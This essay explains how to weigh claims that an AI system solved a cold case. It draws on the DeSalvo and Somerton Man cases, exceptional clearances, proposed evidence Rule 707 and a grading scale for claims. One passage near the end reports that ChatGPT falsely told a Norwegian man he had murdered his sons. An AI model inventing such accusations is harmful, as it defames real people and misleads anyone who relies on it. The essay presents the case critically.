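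If the police can't make an arrest, they can clear the crime "by exceptional means". The Montana Board of Crime Control's *Exceptional Clearances* sets out the FBI's four conditions:

1. The investigation has clearly and definitely established who at least one offender is.
2. The police have probable cause to arrest, charge and prosecute that person.
3. They know exactly where the person is.
4. Something outside their control prevents the arrest.

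The offender's death satisfies the fourth condition. So does a prosecutor's refusal to take the case, unless the reason is a lack of probable cause. The IJIS Institute's *Exceptional Clearance (Data Element) in NIBRS* (2025), a guide funded by the Justice Department, still uses these conditions and warns that police will not be able to clear every incident.

This is the most likely official outcome when an AI system names a dead man. It is also the least tested, because no defence lawyer questions the evidence and the man's family has no right to a hearing. The officers who want to clear the case also decide whether they have met the first condition, so it is less strict than it sounds.

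Clearance figures can also overstate what the police have proved. Under the Kansas City policy, clearing one offence in an incident clears every offence in it. The FBI says its published data do not separate clearances by arrest from exceptional clearances. A local force may also close a case administratively, which does not count as clearing it. A reader who learns that a case is "closed" should ask which of these happened.

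### Verdicts, findings and repeated work

A criminal verdict has the highest standard of proof and the most thorough procedure for objections. It can still be wrong. DNA cleared the 250 convicted people in Garrett's first study. An acquittal means only that the prosecution did not prove its case. A court can't try the dead, so many old cases will never have a verdict.

A coroner investigating a death can answer some questions and leave others open. Franklin (2026), in *Inquest into the disappearance and suspected death of David Mark Webber*, found that Webber had died in the Newcastle area of New South Wales on or very shortly after 12 January 2013, but found no evidence that would establish the cause.

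*Inquest into the Death of Joshua Timothy Warneke* (Fogliani, 2026) contains the findings that the Western Australian coroner Ros Fogliani gave in June 2026 on a 21-year-old who had died beside a road in Broome. The Midwest Times' *Who killed Joshua Warneke?* reports that she believed somebody had unlawfully killed him but could not determine who. She referred the matter to prosecutors. Western Australian law forbids a coroner to suggest that a particular person is guilty of a crime, even if the coroner knows who did it, so a headline there such as "Coroner confirms killer" would be suspicious.

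A solution that other experts have repeated is much better confirmed than one that has only been published in a journal. Reviewers judge whether a paper's methods and reasoning are sound, but they seldom repeat the work. The paper on the "Jack the Ripper" shawl, for example, passed review although readers could not see its DNA sequences. Experts did repeat the solution to the Zodiac killer's Z340 cipher. They can only do this if the claimant has published enough of the work.

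In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Each contract names the source or person who will decide whether it happened. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if the FBI announces the Zodiac killer's name by the end of the year. It pays even if the FBI names the wrong man, and it pays nothing if a historian proves who the killer was but the FBI makes no announcement. A price of 30 cents means traders put the chance of an announcement at about 30%.

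The arbiter may also have a stake in the result. On Polymarket, one of the largest of these exchanges, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA have settled disputed contracts by vote, and they were free to bet on the same contracts.

### Albert DeSalvo and the other ten women

Between 1962 and 1964, eleven women were murdered in and around Boston, and the public attributed the killings to one "Boston Strangler". Albert DeSalvo confessed to these murders and a few others, then retracted his confessions. He was never convicted of any of them. He was stabbed to death in prison in 1973 while serving a life sentence for non-fatal sexual assaults.

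The last victim was Mary Sullivan, who was 19. Investigators had kept semen from her body and from a blanket. According to *Remarks of Suffolk County District Attorney Daniel F. Conley*, attempts to get a DNA profile in the late 1990s and in 2000–2001 failed, and each used up some of the sample. The head of the police laboratory stopped the testing to save what was left. In 2012 the police sent samples from the body to one laboratory and samples from the blanket to another. Neither laboratory knew about the other, and both found the same man's DNA.

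Detectives then needed DeSalvo's DNA. They searched the files of every agency that had dealt with him and tested the envelopes of two letters he had sent, without success. Finally, they followed one of his nephews and picked up a water bottle the nephew had thrown away. The Y chromosome passes almost unchanged from father to son, and his matched the killer's.

This match excluded 99.9% of men, so about 1,000 in every million men would also match. The NIJ's *Solving Cold Cases with DNA* explains that even third and fourth cousins in the male line share the same profile. Conley called the evidence strong but not sufficient to close the case, and a judge authorised the police to exhume DeSalvo.

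The result came a week after the exhumation. The Suffolk County District Attorney's *DeSalvo DNA a Match to Mary Sullivan Crime Scene Evidence, Authorities Announce* (2013) gives the odds that a white man other than DeSalvo left the semen as 1 in 220 billion. This is the prosecutor's fallacy again, since the figure must be the chance that a random man would match. The mistake hardly matters here, because even if ten million men could have left the semen, the chance that any of them would match by coincidence is about 1 in 22,000.

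Elaine Sharp, a lawyer for DeSalvo's family, objected that the DNA did not show who had raped and strangled Sullivan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DNA confirms link in Boston Strangler case* (2013). The prosecutor's spokesman replied that, for someone else to be guilty, Sullivan must have had consensual sex with DeSalvo moments before an unknown man attacked and killed her. In some of Garrett's cases, prosecutors had defended convictions with a similar story about a consensual partner. That story is just as weak when a suspect's lawyer uses it, unless there is evidence that the other man existed.

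The match therefore settles one murder about as firmly as is possible without a trial. The officials disagreed about the others. Before the exhumation, Conley stressed that the evidence applied only to Sullivan's murder, and that even experts disagreed about whether one man had killed all eleven women. When the result came, the state's attorney general, Martha Coakley, said DeSalvo had "most likely" killed the other women he confessed to killing.

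A calculation with invented probabilities shows how far the DNA supports her. Suppose that before the test there was a 40% chance that DeSalvo had killed all eleven, a 20% chance that he had killed Sullivan but not all the others, and a 40% chance that he had not killed Sullivan. The match rules out the third possibility, so the probability of the first rises to about 67% and that of the second to about 33%.

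The first possibility is still twice as likely as the second, because both predict the same match. Coakley's "most likely" therefore depends on how probable it was, before the match, that one man had killed them all. Investigators would need evidence from the other scenes to tell the two possibilities apart, but the Suffolk County District Attorney reported that nobody had found any biological evidence there.

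The police could clear Sullivan's murder by exceptional means, since they had identified her killer and he was dead. For the murders of the other ten women, they had his confession, which he had retracted but which was true of at least Sullivan's murder.

### The Somerton Man

On 1 December 1948, people found a dead man on Somerton beach near Adelaide, Australia. He carried no identification. A hidden pocket held a scrap of paper with the words "Tamám Shud", Persian for "finished", torn from a book of poems. A copy of the book with that scrap missing later turned up, and it contained lines of letters that appeared to be a code. Inquests could not establish who the man was or what had killed him.

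In July 2022 Derek Abbott, a professor at the University of Adelaide, and Colleen Fitzpatrick, an American genetic genealogist, announced that the dead man was Carl Webb, an engineer from Melbourne born in 1905. They had extracted DNA from hairs caught in a plaster cast police had made of the man's head. They searched a genealogy database for relatives, built a family tree of about 4,000 people, and found that Webb had no recorded death. Tests on distant relatives supported the match.

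The police exhumed the body in 2021 for their own tests. When Abbott and Fitzpatrick later announced their result, the police said they had not verified it, and the decision about the man's identity lay with the coroner. The coroner still had not decided in December 2024, when a hobbyist's blog post, Tamam Shud's *The Coroner's Notes* (2024), imagined how the coroner might weigh the claim. There seems to have been no official finding since.

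The identification is probably right, but Abbott and Fitzpatrick produced both the name and most of the evidence for it. The police could check it independently by comparing DNA from the exhumed body with DNA from Webb's relatives. That test would not depend on the hairs in the cast, which many people had handled over seventy years.

A South Australian inquest finding gives the person's name, the place and date of death, and the cause (e.g. Whittle, 2024, *Finding of Inquest*). The coroner could find that the dead man was Webb and still leave the cause unknown. Neither the name nor the cause would explain the letters in the book. "Somerton Man mystery solved" therefore combines at least three claims, and the DNA bears only on the man's identity.

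### Reading a story that says AI solved a case

News stories often leave out the details that separate these claims. A reader can look for them in this order:

1. **Who confirmed it?** Look for a named person or body, and for a direct statement. "Police are reviewing the findings" is not confirmation, and neither is praise from an expert who has read only a summary.
2. **Which part did they confirm?** Write the headline's claim in one sentence, split it, and mark the parts that the statement covers.
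3. **From what evidence?** Find out whether they ran a new test or only read the AI system's argument. Then ask whether the result would have been different if the answer were wrong.
4. **Did they work independently?** Check whether the claimant chose them, paid them or gave them the answer before they started.

A news story could carry the headline "AI solves 1986 pharmacy murder, police confirm" even though nobody in it confirms that the neighbour committed the murder. In the sixth paragraph, a detective confirms only that the neighbour lived next to Margaret Hale's shop and that his wife gave him an alibi, both of which were already in the file. In the ninth, a professor calls the system's reasoning "remarkable", but the story doesn't mention until the last paragraph that she advises the company that built it.

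The original announcement is worth finding because it is often more carefully worded than news stories about it. It may also contain several opinions, and a journalist could accurately quote any one of them. In the DeSalvo announcement, Coakley said there was "no doubt" that DeSalvo had murdered Sullivan, while the police commissioner said he was "likely her killer".

### Whether a court would hear it

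In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable. An expert who relies on an AI system must show that the system is reliable too. But a police officer who only typed in the question is not an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, points out that no rule squarely prevents such an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026)).

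A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, a report by the judge who chairs the committee responsible, gives the latest text. It covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The party would have to show that it is more likely than not that the evidence:

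- will help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The party would also have to notify the other side in advance. It would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

The committee's draft note to judges covers many of the checks that nobody made on Cybercheck. Judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether its records make it possible to audit or reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the answer unless validation studies show a low error rate.

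Most commenters thought the first published version of the proposal was too broad because it covered all "machine-generated" evidence. Some wanted to wait until AI evidence caused more problems, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said it was already causing them, especially in criminal cases. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) quoted another group's description of the rule as a "pathway for admission".

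Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts can already admit AI evidence without an expert (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). That seems right, since a required test is stricter than no test. The critics have a better argument about the exception to the expert requirement. A defendant can't cross-examine a printout as they could an expert, and jurors may trust a machine more than they should.

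Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay, which generally prevents witnesses from repeating what someone else told them. The committee doubts this would work, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination. Bellin thinks the rule's existing exceptions would still be a good way to sort reliable AI statements from unreliable ones.

The Justice Department opposed the rule from the start and cast the only vote against publishing it for comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The comment period ended in February 2026. On 7 May the committee revised the text but decided to hear from technical experts before publishing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

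The committee met again on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), an account of the meeting, reports no vote on Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. At the end of 2026, Rule 707 is still a draft.

Even under the new rule, American judges would probably not let a jury hear an AI system's conclusion that a defendant is guilty, because they rarely let human experts testify to that either. Prosecutors would do better to present the documents and tests that the system led them to. A defence lawyer can challenge those without knowing how the system works.

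### Six grades for an answer

Courts need a single verdict, but an investigator can report a more precise result by grading each written claim rather than the whole case.

| Grade | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | The answer fits known facts and justifies more investigation, but has not passed an independent test | "Marvin Merrill" as the solution of Z13 |
| Supported | Independent evidence favours it over its rivals, but a serious doubt or an obvious test remains | Carl Webb as the Somerton Man |
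| Confirmed in part | Some parts meet the standard for "confirmed", and the report names the others | DeSalvo as the killer of all eleven women |
| Confirmed | Every essential part has confirmation, and people independent of the claimant have checked it | The solution of Z340 |
| Refuted | Reliable evidence contradicts an essential part, and nothing but speculation explains it away | Peter Lorne as Margaret Hale's killer |
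| Cannot be determined | Investigators have searched for evidence that could decide the question, and it is lost or inadequate | The neighbour as Margaret Hale's killer |

A claim is a lead, rather than "cannot be determined", if a useful test remains. If the army found a second, clearer card of the neighbour's fingerprints, the claim against him would become a lead again. An answer does not belong in the last row just because it hasn't been popular with investigators.

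The report should give a probability as well as a grade, because they measure different things. The Hale team might think there is a 60% chance that the neighbour did it and still have no way to find out. A reader might expect an announcement soon if shown only the 60%, or think the team had learned nothing about the neighbour if shown only the grade.

The team's entry could read: "We grade the claim that the neighbour killed Margaret Hale as 'cannot be determined'. We estimate a 60% probability that he did, mainly because his alibi is weaker than the former assistant's. An examiner who had not read the AI system's report compared his fingerprint card with the print in her blood and could not reach a conclusion. A clearer set of his prints could change this grade." The entry should also list the AI system and version, the number of runs, and the names that other runs produced.

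### When the name is wrong

Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, had been missing for a month when two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. Three days later the FBI published photographs of two suspects. People on Reddit and Twitter thought one looked like Tripathi, and some wrongly claimed that the police had named him over their radio. Others repeated the claim as if it confirmed the resemblance.

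His family, who had been asking the public to help find him, received many threats and a lot of abuse. By morning the police had identified the bombers as two brothers, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. On 23 April Tripathi's body was recovered from a river in Providence. He had died by suicide and had nothing to do with the bombing.

The people who named him knew that he looked like the bomber and had disappeared, but neither fact was rare enough to identify a bomber. They could have told the police everything they knew in one phone call, without harming his family.

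An AI system can accuse a real person of a crime that never happened. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. OpenAI said it had since improved ChatGPT's accuracy by adding web search.

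The false story correctly gave Holmen's home town and the number and sex of his children. Someone who checked only those details might have believed the rest, even though the details would be true whether or not he was guilty. Holmen could see the accusation and answer it, but someone an AI system names in a private investigation may not find out until a stranger comes to their home.

A name graded as a lead or as supported should therefore go to the police, or to whoever holds the evidence that could test it, and not to the public. The sender should include the claim, its grade, the record of the AI's run, and the test that would settle the claim. If someone may be in immediate danger, the sender should not wait to finish the report. If the police are under suspicion, a prosecutor or an independent oversight body is a better choice. Evidence that a prisoner is innocent should also go to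 the prisoner's lawyer.

Publishing a name early can damage the investigation too. A guilty person may destroy evidence, and witnesses may start to remember the face they saw in the news. Details of the crime that investigators held back may also become public.

A living suspect is usually named publicly after being charged, and the report should make clear that a charge is not a conviction. Police sometimes have to name a dangerous fugitive sooner. If the suspect is dead, the claim should be confirmed before it is published, and the families of the victim and the suspect should be told before the press. Conley said that DeSalvo's relatives "did nothing wrong" but had lived for decades under accusations that nobody could prove or dismiss.

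The Hale team gives its full report to Margaret Hale's sister and explains why it can't name the killer. In its public statement, the team mentions the fingerprint and asks for any document with fingerprints from people who knew the shop in 1986. It leaves out the neighbour, whose children still live in the town, and Peter Lorne, who never learns that an AI system accused him of murder.
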